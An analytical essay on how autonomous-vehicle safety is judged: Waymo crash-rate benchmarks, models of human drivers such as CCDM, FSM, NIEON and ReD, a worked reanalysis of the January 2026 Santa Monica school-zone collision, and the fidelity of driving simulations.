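Teoh and colleagues made subjective judgements about reporting, but these would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. They rejected 308 of Waymo's driverless incidents as too minor, and nearly half of those would have to count before Waymo's rate matched the human one. The choice of human drivers for the comparison is a more serious limitation. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and they cover whole urban areas, while Waymo's cars drove only in parts of them. For example, San Francisco's figures include Oakland. Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, based on only two crashes.

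Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Its human benchmark gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most and adjusts for unreported injuries. For San Francisco, this benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than either, but the fivefold difference between the benchmarks leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

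The road data also allow a rough check on the simulations. If the simulations are right about how the software avoids collisions, junction and single-vehicle crashes should become rare, while other drivers should still run into the back of Waymo's cars. Waymo's figures to June 2026, covering 271 million miles, fit that pattern. Among crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo had 12 between vehicles at junctions, compared with 241 expected from the company's human benchmark, and no single-vehicle crashes, compared with 54 expected. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from an expected 57 to 34.

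*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found much the same without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. Turns across another vehicle's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. In rear-end crashes, the automated car seldom hit the other vehicle from behind. This comparison doesn't measure how often the cars crash, but the study included companies other than Waymo.

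This agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy. Anyone who knew that the cars stop at red lights and aren't impaired by alcohol could have predicted the pattern without a simulator.

### Why lower crash rates do not confirm the fatal-crash estimates

The 68% reduction mostly reflects minor crashes. Only about one in 180 of the human crash involvements in the IIHS study was fatal, and two-thirds of Waymo's 64 crashes injured nobody. Fatal crashes tend to involve higher speeds and worse driving, so a system that cuts ordinary crashes by two-thirds could cut deaths by much more or much less. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had only about 1.1, and a fleet just as safe as they are would have none about a third of the time.

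Over its longer record of 271 million miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than its benchmark predicts, or about three instead of 58. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would be large. This record is much better evidence about severe crashes than the Chandler reruns are, but it doesn't validate the reruns, because it pools deaths with serious injuries and about two-thirds of the miles were driven outside the Phoenix area, most of them with later software than the reruns used.

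A crash rate could not confirm the 82%, which is the share of conflicts that end without a collision, because a crash rate also depends on how many conflicts the cars meet and how many they cause. A direct test would use real cases in which someone ran a red light or turned across a Waymo car's path. The simulator would predict each outcome from the moments before it, and the test would count how often the prediction was right.

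Some deaths will not resemble anything in the simulations. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police, as reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Chandler study replaced only the first two parties to collide, so it would never have put the software in that Waymo's position.

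## Which human driver is the machine compared with?

In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's software did far better than the drivers who had actually crashed, but only slightly better than a model of an attentive driver. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the claim that "a human would have done worse" means little until the company specifies which human, and there are at least three possibilities.

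### The average, the attentive and the careful

The average-driver standard is based on how people actually drive, including when they are drunk, tired or distracted. Crash-rate comparisons such as the IIHS study use this standard, and anyone with good enough data can measure it.

Comparing the software with the average driver gives odd results in a single accident. Suppose nine drivers in ten would have stopped for a pedestrian, and the tenth, who was looking at a phone, would have hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h. The average impact speed is then 5 km/h. Software that hit the pedestrian at 4 km/h would count as better than the average driver, even though 90% of drivers would not have hit anyone.

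The attentive and sober driver is a partly idealised standard. Most people are attentive and sober some of the time, so researchers can measure how they respond in that state. Nobody is attentive and sober all the time, and Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* concedes that a driver who is always attentive "simply does not exist in the human population". The standard also covers only the driver's condition, so a driver who meets it may still be doing 60 km/h in a 40 km/h zone.

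The careful and competent driver is a standard for what a driver ought to do, which includes choosing a sensible speed, leaving a gap and braking promptly. Measurements can show how quickly people can brake, but not how much care the public should demand. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a reference driver as the level of safety that a human can reasonably achieve, as decided by a regulator, for example. Ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to that level. The thesis reports that drivers who follow the car in front more closely only modestly change how they glance away from the road, even though a short gap makes a glance more dangerous.

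The standards also need different kinds of model. A model of the average driver must represent a population with a range of reaction times and habits, and it can be used to estimate how many crashes a system would prevent. Models of the other two usually represent one driver with fixed abilities. As Olleja explains, a model of one driver suits a pass/fail test, in which the software must avoid every crash the model avoids.

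### How much the driver model changes the answer

Bärgman, Åkerberg Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, tested whether the choice of driver model matters. They took 34 rear-end crashes from SHRP2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. They estimated how many of these crashes two safety systems would have prevented, one that warns the driver of a collision ahead and one that brakes automatically.

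*Holistic assessment of driver assistance systems* (Bärgman and Victor, 2020) uses the same 34 crashes and explains the method. As in the Chandler study, the researchers first remove the driver's evasive action. They then extend the movement of the car in front beyond the impact, insert a glance away from the road, and let a driver model determine when the driver starts to brake and how hard. The crash risk is the share of reruns that end in a collision. In the 2020 study, they drew 200 glances for each pattern of glancing and tried every one in every crash.

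The 2017 study compared five driver models. The simplest used one reaction time for every situation, and the most elaborate accounted for where the driver was looking and how urgent the situation was. The estimated benefit of the warning differed greatly between models built on different principles, but only slightly between similar ones. The estimated benefit of automatic braking hardly changed, as one would expect, because the system doesn't depend on the driver's response. Bärgman and colleagues note that the pattern of glances also made little difference. The result therefore depended mainly on how the simulated driver responded.

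The choice of driver model can have a large effect on the result. In *On the importance of driver models*, Kovaceva, Bärgman and Dozza (2022) simulated a system that warns drivers who are about to hit a cyclist from behind. They kept the crashes and the warning system the same and changed only the driver's reaction time and braking. The warning cut the estimated number of cyclists killed by 53% with one driver model and by 96% with another. The reduction in serious injuries ranged from 43% to 94%.

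A separate American analysis of 89 crashes, summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, varied both response time and braking force. It considered drivers who reacted in 0.7 or 1.2 seconds, and automatic braking with no driver involved, each with moderate or hard braking. Depending on the combination, between 37% and 86% of the crashes were avoidable, and hard automatic braking avoided the most.

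In all these studies, the driver model is one of several components. But when a company claims that a human would have done worse in a particular accident, the human side of the comparison comes entirely from the driver model, so nothing else reduces the effect of an error in it.

### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help. It requires them to minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. An annex offers two mathematical models of such a driver as guidance on which collisions were preventable. The models cover three situations: a car cuts in from the next lane, a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

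*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how each model handles a cut-in. The first, the competent and careful driver model (CCDM), uses fixed thresholds. It treats movement of up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of the other car's lane as normal wandering. When the other car leaves that zone, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to get ready to brake. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², slightly harder than the skid in the earlier pedestrian crash. The regulation gives no sources for these numbers, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some of the background.

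The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), predicts where the other car is heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. If it finds that the other car might move into its path and that the gap ahead is unsafe, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1, the first for how far the situation falls short of cautious driving and the second for how close a collision is. While the second score is zero, braking rises in line with the first, up to a comfortable 4 metres per second every second. If the second score is above zero, braking can reach 6. Braking builds up at the same rate as in the CCDM.

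The CCDM's fixed delay of 1.15 seconds is a problem when a car cuts in quickly. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in a lane 3.5 metres wide. When it leaves the wandering zone, its side is still 47.5 centimetres from the lane marking. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the delay ends. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over the line, with most of its width already in the other lane. A human would probably react sooner to the faster car, because its movement is more alarming, but the CCDM's delay is the same for both.

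### Testing them against people who avoided a crash

Olleja and colleagues were the first to test these models on real emergencies. They used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which a car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. They removed the human's braking, held the following car's speed constant until the model began to brake, and used log replay for the car that cut in.

The CCDM reacted in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the human had in 27 of those, and the median delay relative to the human across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision, so the model failed in one in eight of the cases where braking was needed. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. An analyst who relied on the CCDM would have called those collisions unpreventable, even though an ordinary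 driver had avoided each one.

The FSM braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by a median of 0.7 seconds across all of them, and it never crashed. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Good anticipation could explain some of this, but an earlier study of everyday German motorway traffic found that the FSM often braked for cars that never left their lane, which suggests it is oversensitive to small movements.

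Comparing three crashes with none is somewhat unfair to the CCDM, because the researchers used only near-crashes, which excluded any human driver who crashed. The effect is limited, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. Reaction timing is better evidence. SHRP2 found its near-crashes mainly by looking for harsh braking or swerving, so drivers who noticed the danger early and slowed gently are probably missing from the sample. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the group was average or slightly worse. However, they excluded cases in which distraction had contributed. If the group was no better than average, a careful and competent driver should have reacted earlier than these drivers did, and the CCDM reacted later.

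A regulator who uses a model of a human driver that reacts too late may approve software that is worse than a good driver, and a manufacturer can use the same model to excuse an accident. A model that reacts too early makes collisions look preventable when no human could have prevented them. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding some measure of urgency to both models, such as how fast the other car is moving sideways.

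### NIEON and the moment of surprise

Waymo built urgency into its own model of an attentive driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). The Chandler comparison used NIEON as its human model.

The model starts from the driver's expectations. Someone following another car expects it to carry on at about the same speed, and someone with a green light expects the crossing traffic to wait. NIEON measures response time from the moment events depart from that expectation, which is when surprise begins. The driver responds quickly if the car in front suddenly brakes hard, but takes longer if it slows gradually, because the evidence of danger builds up more slowly. A second model then calculates the braking or steering.

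This is more realistic than a fixed reaction time. According to Waymo, traditional methods make humans look too slow in fast-developing situations and too quick in slow ones. The company based its response times on studies of everyday driving, which avoids a weakness of laboratory experiments, where people know a signal is coming.

But the result depends on when the surprise begins, which isn't always obvious. When the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, for example, a driver who could see the pedestrian's head above the van might have become alert half a second earlier. At 40 km/h, counting the driver's reaction time from that earlier moment gives the driver another 5.6 metres in which to stop. So people can agree that the driver was attentive and still disagree about what an attentive driver would have found surprising.

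### How ReD chooses what to do

In 2026 Waymo announced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with Delft University of Technology. While NIEON mainly models when a driver responds, ReD also simulates how the driver chooses between braking and swerving, and how the driver changes that choice if it isn't working. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in detail. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo.

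ReD represents a driver's beliefs about another car as a set of guesses about its position and movement. The guesses are more widely spread when the driver is more uncertain. At each step, the model updates the guesses using what a person could see, mainly how large the other car looks and how fast that size is growing. If the growth is too slow for a human eye to detect, the simulated driver misses it, so it can be slow to notice that a distant car has braked.

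The model then projects each guess into the future, adding random variation because the other driver might do something else. It favours futures in which the other driver obeys the rules, for example by staying in lane. Without this bias, the simulated driver would take evasive action whenever a car in the next lane could swerve. Once the other driver breaks a rule, the model no longer favours futures in which that driver obeys it.

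Next, the model checks the driver's current plan against these futures. It turns the plan's shortcomings, above all any likely collision, into a number that measures surprise, and adds that number to a running total. The driver carries on with the plan until the total reaches a threshold. The total gets there faster when the danger is more serious, so the response time again depends on urgency.

Once the total reaches the threshold, the model generates new plans that combine braking, steering and accelerating, and picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy". This score comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that explains behaviour as minimising surprise. A plan scores low if it is likely to avoid or soften a collision, keep a safe margin, maintain speed, stay in lane and avoid violent braking or steering. Giving the driver useful information also lowers the score, although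 this made little difference in the emergencies the researchers tested. The model generates only a limited number of plans, because people in an emergency have little time to think. If the chosen plan doesn't remove the danger, surprise builds up again and the model picks another.

In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front car braked hard. The simulated driver in the following car took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, and the surprise took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold. Moving a foot to the brake pedal took 0.2 seconds, so the following car began to slow 1.4 seconds after the front car. At 90 km/h with a gap of one second, braking alone might not have been enough, and the simulated driver braked and steered round the front car.

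### How well ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with human data in three situations. In the first, a car ahead brakes suddenly. Over 896 simulations, ReD's braking times closely followed the pattern in a published analysis of many earlier experiments, and like real drivers it braked harder when the danger was more urgent. The researchers had too little human data to test how ReD chooses between braking and swerving.

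In the second, an oncoming car veers across the centre line. A driving simulator study in Leeds had recorded 21 or 22 human responses to this at each of three angles. ReD steered the same way as most people at the steep and shallow angles. At the middle angle, where the oncoming car heads straight for the driver and its next move is hard to predict, most people crashed and so did ReD. The typical response times also matched, but at the shallow angle ReD tended to steer at least half a second later than people.

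The third situation is a stronger test because the researchers had adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two. They kept those settings for a Canadian simulator experiment in which a car turns right on a red light into the driver's path. Like the participants, ReD avoided most collisions when the other car started from rest but often crashed when that car arrived without stopping. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

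This is a good result for a prediction, although the comparison used only 26 people for each version of the situation. If half of 26 people crash, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%, so the agreement on crash rates is a looser test than the agreement on timing. ReD's response times also varied less than people's, because it simulates one driver with fixed settings. Each of the three tests involved only one other vehicle. The researchers say the model would need further work to represent how drivers perceive something moving across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

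Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", but the tests compared it with participants who weren't selected for being careful. In one version of the Canadian experiment, about a tenth of the participants crashed without any noticeable reaction. ReD doesn't simulate distraction, so it is probably closest to an ordinary driver who is paying attention. Whether such a driver is careful and competent enough is a decision about standards, which can't be made just by showing that ReD behaves like the volunteers.

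The model's settings can also determine whether the simulated human crashes. When ReD could consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate at the middle angle fell from 82% to 52%. When it had no uncertainty about what the other car would do, it avoided every collision in the second and third situations. The original settings are justified if the aim is to imitate people, who do hesitate, but the analyst needs to choose them before looking at the accident.

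### Can ReD anticipate danger?

Waymo also claims that ReD can represent both last-second reactions and "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and never gets into the conflict. This would account for what a driver does before an emergency, which comparisons that begin with the emergency leave out.

ReD's design makes the claim plausible, because the model plans ahead and its choice of plan gives weight to a safe margin and to information about what it cannot see. It was developed from an earlier model of routine driving that dealt with blind spots. ReD also showed some foresight in the Canadian situation, where it began to brake because the approaching car was not slowing for the red light.

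However, the published comparisons with people do not test the kind of anticipation Waymo describes. Each starts with another driver doing something dangerous and measures how the simulated driver responds. None measures whether ReD would slow down near parked cars or a school as much as a careful human would. Schumann and colleagues include examples of uneventful driving and limited visibility, which illustrate how parts of the model work, but their human data all come from the three emergencies. They also warn that their way of generating plans and predictions could limit the model in more complex situations before a conflict begins. For now, ReD is evidence about how people react in a few kinds of emergency. It is also designed to anticipate danger, but that ability still needs testing against human drivers.

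The published version of ReD does not support the claim that it is fully automated and needs no hand-coded rules, and so could potentially run on thousands of cases. The researchers wrote in the relevant traffic rules separately for each situation, and they describe their manual tuning as impractical at scale. Waymo may have a more developed version in-house, but outsiders can assess only the published one.

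Outsiders can at least run ReD, because Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence that permits research, teaching, personal experimentation and scientific publication, including benchmarking. An academic could check how sensitive ReD's results are to its settings, or test it on emergencies that its developers did not choose. The licence may not cover a rival manufacturer or a paid expert in a lawsuit, who would have strong reasons to look for faults. To check a claim about a particular accident, an outsider would also need the car's logs and the version and settings that Waymo used.

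## Would a human driver have hit the Santa Monica child harder?

Waymo publicly cited its model of an attentive driver in January 2026, five days after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The company said such a driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed. That may well be true, but it concerns only the last second or so before the collision, and much of the argument since has been about what the car was doing earlier.

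### The crash

The fullest official account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which the board released on 3 March and describes as preliminary. On the morning of 23 January, the Waymo dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, turned left and drove north along 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. At about 8:30 the girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and quickly crossed the street behind the fourth, a large Chevrolet SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The road was dry and the weather clear.

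That spot was in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. About 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, the car had left an adjacent school zone with a 15 mph limit. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (Newton, 2026) argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before the crash. That is possible, but a car that left the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in that distance with gentle acceleration, and the NTSB has not published the car's speed at the boundary. Newton also reports that investigators found no evidence of speeding, but the NTSB's published account contains no finding either way.

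### What Waymo has and has not published

Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It said its "peer-reviewed model" predicted that a fully attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* shows that the company linked those words to its 2022 post about NIEON, so NIEON is presumably the model it used.

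The post does not give the distance at which the girl came into view, the moment the car began to brake, the simulated human's response time or any margin of error. Waymo's crash report to the regulator doesn't give them either, judging by the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which mentions hard braking but no distances or timings. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked for the video to find out, among other things, what the child was doing before she emerged.

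NHTSA has asked for most of the missing material. Its information request covers video from 30 seconds before contact, the speeds of everyone involved, and every simulation relating to the incident that Waymo had run or planned, with the findings. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers, so outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure, though the regulator may be able to.

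By early December 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause, though it has said it intends to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA's investigation, opened on 28 January, had no reported outcome either. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned it on 9 November only as background to a new inquiry into whether a software fix had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights.

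### Working backwards from the published speeds

The three published speeds are enough for a rough calculation, but it is an illustration and not a reconstruction of the crash, because the braking rate and the car's delay are assumptions. It uses the same equation as the pedestrian example at the start, *v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*, where *v*₀ is the speed before braking, *a* the braking rate, *d* the distance covered while braking and *v* the speed at impact.

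Suppose the car and the human driver both brake at 8 m/s², close to the maximum of 8.3 m/s² that Scanlon and colleagues gave NIEON in their Chandler study. Suppose also that the car starts to brake 0.2 seconds after the child comes into view.

At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres during the delay. Slowing to 6 mph then takes another 3.2 metres. The child must therefore have appeared about 4.7 metres ahead.

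The human starts from the same place at the same speed but hits the child at 14 mph. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes only 1.2 metres, so the human must have covered the other 3.5 metres before braking, which takes 0.46 seconds. On these assumptions, the whole difference between 6 mph and 14 mph comes from braking about 0.26 seconds later.

The same two delays can be tried at other approach speeds, with the child still appearing 4.7 metres ahead:

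| Approach speed | Software (brakes after 0.2 s) | Attentive human (brakes after 0.46 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits at 21 mph | hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops 0.5 m short | hits at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | stops 1.8 m short | stops 0.4 m short |

A human driver who approached at 12 mph would not have hit the child, despite reacting no faster than the driver who hit her at 14 mph.

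Some of these results hold under different assumptions. If the car took 0.5 seconds to start braking instead of 0.2, the child must have appeared 7 metres ahead and the human must have taken 0.76 seconds, which is still 0.26 seconds longer than the car. The difference also stays at about a quarter of a second if both brake gradually, as in NIEON. With weaker braking of 6 metres per second squared, the difference grows to 0.35 seconds, and the driver doing 12 mph still stops about 0.4 metres short of the child.

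The simulated human's reaction time is much less certain, because it depends on the car's, which Waymo has not published. A total of 0.46 seconds would be very quick for a person. The driver in the earlier pedestrian example took one second to react, and with only 4.7 metres to stop, that driver would have hit the child at 17 mph before touching the brake. So either Waymo's simulated human is extremely alert or the child was visible from more than 4.7 metres away, and only Waymo and perhaps the regulator can tell which.

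The impact speed is also sensitive to small errors in the response time. In the illustration, a human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner would have hit the child at about 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later at about 16 mph. If Waymo used a single best estimate of the response time, as in the Chandler study, its "approximately 14 mph" is the middle of a range that it has not disclosed. The range would probably still be above 6 mph, since a human would have to brake as promptly as the software to slow to that speed before impact.

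### The two miles per hour that mattered

The 15 mph row concerns Waymo's own software, and it holds more generally than the rest of the table. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. That difference is 253 (289 − 36) for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and 225 for stopping from 15 mph. A car that has room to slow from 17 to 6 mph therefore has room to stop from 15 mph, for any braking rate and delay, provided that both are the same in the two cases. If the car had still been keeping to the 15 mph limit that applied 40 feet earlier, the same software would have stopped it in time.

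This assumes that the child would have come into view at the same distance, but a slower car would have reached her at a different moment. At 12 mph instead of 17, the car would have taken two-thirds of a second longer to cover those last 40 feet. By then she would have been further across the road, and perhaps out of the way. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path.

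On another morning, a slower car might have reached the child just as she stepped out, and a faster one might have passed before she did. Fixing the distance at which the child appears serves the same purpose as the alignment in the Chandler study. It allows a fair comparison of approach speeds, but it can't establish what would have happened to this girl if the car had slowed down on 24th Street.

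### Should the human already have slowed down?

Waymo's comparison, like the Chandler one, gives the human the car's approach speed. The Chandler researchers list "managing occlusions", which includes slowing down where something blocks the view, among the things good drivers do to stay out of trouble. They acknowledge that NIEON leaves this out, and they recommend a second reference model to cover such behaviour.

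The omission changed the answer in one of their cases. A real driver in Chandler had been travelling just below the speed limit when another car turned across the road. NIEON, the model of an attentive human, was given the software's speed, which was the limit itself. Because it started out faster, it had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real driver, who had failed to avoid a fatal collision.

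Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks the omission is decisive in the Santa Monica case. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks before anyone steps out. Waymo emphasised that the child appeared "suddenly", and Koopman replies that a child could hardly appear from behind an SUV in any other way. He thinks drivers should expect children to emerge between stopped vehicles at school drop-off time. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

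Koopman wrote within days of the crash and relied on NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the agency's investigation. The *Resume* mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, including the SUV. The NTSB's later account, which draws on video, places the SUV in the queue for the stop sign. This hardly affects Koopman's argument, since a driver should also expect children near a line of cars outside a school at half past eight.

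He is less fair to Waymo when his article treats its statement together with one from Zoox, another robotaxi company, whose car had hit an opening door. Zoox called that contact "unavoidable", a word Waymo's post does not use. But a reader told that even a fully attentive human would have hit the child could easily conclude that nobody could have avoided it.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians, which the simulation does not address. The agency expects to examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limits.

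### Waymo's side of the argument

The car was travelling 8 mph below the 25 mph limit. Giving the human driver the same approach speed rules out both slower and faster driving. In the table, an attentive human driving at the limit reaches the child before starting to brake. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. If most drivers pass that queue at 20 mph or more, the 14 mph figure understates how fast they would have hit the child.

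It is less clear that the car was going slowly out of caution. The girl crossed between the fourth and fifth vehicles in a queue that began at the junction, so the Waymo had travelled only about four car lengths along 24th Street since its turn. It might have been holding 17 mph because of the queue, or still accelerating to 25 mph. The car's logs should record the software's target speed, which would be better evidence of caution than its actual speed when the child appeared.

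Some people who sympathise with Koopman's standard worry about how investigators would apply it. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by a supporter of driving automation, accepts Waymo's claim about impact speed as "almost certainly true" but asks how anyone could define reasonable caution for a machine in advance. Two professional drivers might pass the same school at different speeds without either being at fault. If investigators decide what was reasonable only after a crash, they can always say that the car should have gone slower, so no automated car could be cleared. Companies might then keep their cars away from schools and other busy places, even where those cars are safer than the human drivers who would replace them.

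The illustration is open to the same abuse, because it is easy to pick 12 mph once the arithmetic has shown that 12 mph is slow enough. But the essay concludes that hindsight is only a weak worry here, since the school zone, the crossing guard and the children were all visible before the girl stepped out. It proposes fixed rules for the most obvious places, such as school zones during drop-off, so that developers would know beforehand how cautious their cars must be. A regulator could also measure how fast careful drivers pass a queue like this one. If they typically do 17 mph, Waymo's starting point was reasonable, but if they do 10 or 12, the comparison assumed a human who drove faster than a careful driver would.

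### Faster braking and an avoidable crash

If Waymo's inputs are right, its simulation supports the claim that the software braked sooner than an attentive human would have from the same position and speed, and so hit the child less hard. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph, so a nine-year-old is much better off with the slower impact.

The simulation does not support the claim that the crash was unavoidable, for a human or for the software. The simulated human's arrival speed was fixed at 17 mph, so the result would have been the same whether that speed was cautious or reckless. To test whether the crash was avoidable, Waymo would have to rerun the approach from the turn onto 24th Street, with a driver model that adjusts its speed in response to the queue. ReD is meant to do this, but that ability is still untested.

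## How faithful is the simulated world?

A comparison between software and a human driver also depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces the world around them. There can be errors in the reconstructed positions and speeds, the sensor data, the car's braking and steering, the behaviour of other road users, and the estimate of injuries. The following example uses an invented log from a test car.

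The test car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car 15 metres behind. The software mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and starts to slow the car by 4 metres per second every second. The safety driver, a trained person at the wheel, takes over and keeps up the speed, and the cars don't collide. The developer wants to know whether the car behind would have hit the test car if the safety driver had not intervened.

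### Positions, images and brakes

The test car measures the distance to the car behind with its own sensors, so the starting positions are probably accurate. Crashes without sensor logs are harder to reconstruct. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* estimates speeds from video by dividing the distance between two reference points by the time the car takes to cover it, counted in frames. A car that covers 10 metres in 20 frames, at 30 frames per second, is travelling at 15 metres per second. Miscounting by one frame changes the estimate to 14.3 or 15.8 metres per second, which gives a stopping distance under hard braking of 14.6 or 17.8 metres.

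The software also needs camera images. The recorded ones are suitable at first, but after two seconds of braking the simulated car is 8 metres behind its recorded position, so they show the wrong view. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuild a recorded street as a three-dimensional model and generate what the cameras and laser scanner would pick up from a new position. They measured how well two driving programs, UniAD and VAD, could still detect other road users when the car was to one side of its recorded path. UniAD kept at least 94% of its detection score out to about 3 metres, while VAD kept 96% at 2 metres but 88% at 3. They trust a simulated step only within these distances, and only if the car points within 10 degrees of its recorded direction.

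Those percentages compare generated images with other generated images. Even on the recorded path, UniAD's detection score was 30% lower with generated images (0.265) than with real ones (0.380).

Such differences can change how the software drives. *RECAST* (2026) kept the software and the other car's movements the same, changed only how the simulator drew that car, and got different outcomes. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), driving software completed all three runs in reality, failed all three in an ordinary simulator, and completed all three when the simulator used camera images reconstructed from the real scene. Although there were only three runs, the ordinary simulator clearly made the software look worse than it was. *SimFusion* (2026) checks for such false alarms by rerunning every failure from a simple simulator in a more detailed one. A developer making a safety claim would need to rerun the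 successes too, as in the taxi example.

A vehicle model needs more detail when the car brakes or turns hard. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) compares models of a driverless race car with data from a lap at Monza on which the car reached 267 km/h. One simplified model has tyres whose grip keeps rising as they slip, whereas a real tyre's grip levels off. This hardly matters when a car brakes gently for a bag, but in an emergency swerve the simulated car could hold the road where a real one would slide. Another simplified model has brakes and steering that respond instantly. If real brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, that model stops a car 3 metres too early from 54 km/h. Even the most detailed model needed tuning to match the recorded driving, because the researchers lacked the tyre data and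 the exact suspension geometry. Its close fit to that driving is therefore weaker evidence of its accuracy than a correct prediction of a new lap would be.

### What the other driver does

In a log replay, the car behind the test car carries on at 54 km/h, as it did in reality. It hits the braking test car after 2.7 seconds, while going 11 metres per second faster. In a closed-loop simulation, the driver behind can respond. A driver who reacts after one second and then slows by 6 metres per second every second stays at least 9 metres away.

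Replay becomes less credible as the simulated car departs from its recorded path, because the other drivers are still responding to the car's recorded movements. In this example, the car is 2 metres from its recorded position after one second and 18 metres after three. Zhang and colleagues rely on fixed traffic in their study of driving world models, but they defend this only for the first second or so, when other drivers have little time to react.

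Li and colleagues ran 656 episodes with both kinds of traffic to measure the effect. With log replay, 195 episodes ended in a collision that was not the software's fault, nearly always because a recorded car rear-ended the simulated one. When the other cars could brake, only 9 episodes ended this way. Collisions that were the software's fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that replay undercounts these collisions, but the increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

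*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that log replay produced a collision in 83% of 2,636 scenarios. It used scenarios in which the tested car's new path would force others to respond, so the figure does not apply to ordinary driving. It mainly tested models that learn traffic behaviour from recordings. One of the best models at imitating recorded traffic averaged about 0.01 collisions per scenario when it controlled every car, but 0.14 when the tested car moved independently. Another imitated recorded traffic slightly better but reacted slightly worse. The scoring also treats fewer collisions as better, though some real drivers would have crashed. A simulator in which every other driver is excellent would make software that pulls out too close in front of people look safer than it is.

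Reactive traffic brings its own errors. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with sparser traffic that followed different rules, about half of the episodes switched between collision and no collision. Only 5% to 6% switched when they reran the simulator unchanged. The number of cars explains some of the difference, and nobody has tested whether their own reactive traffic matches real driving.

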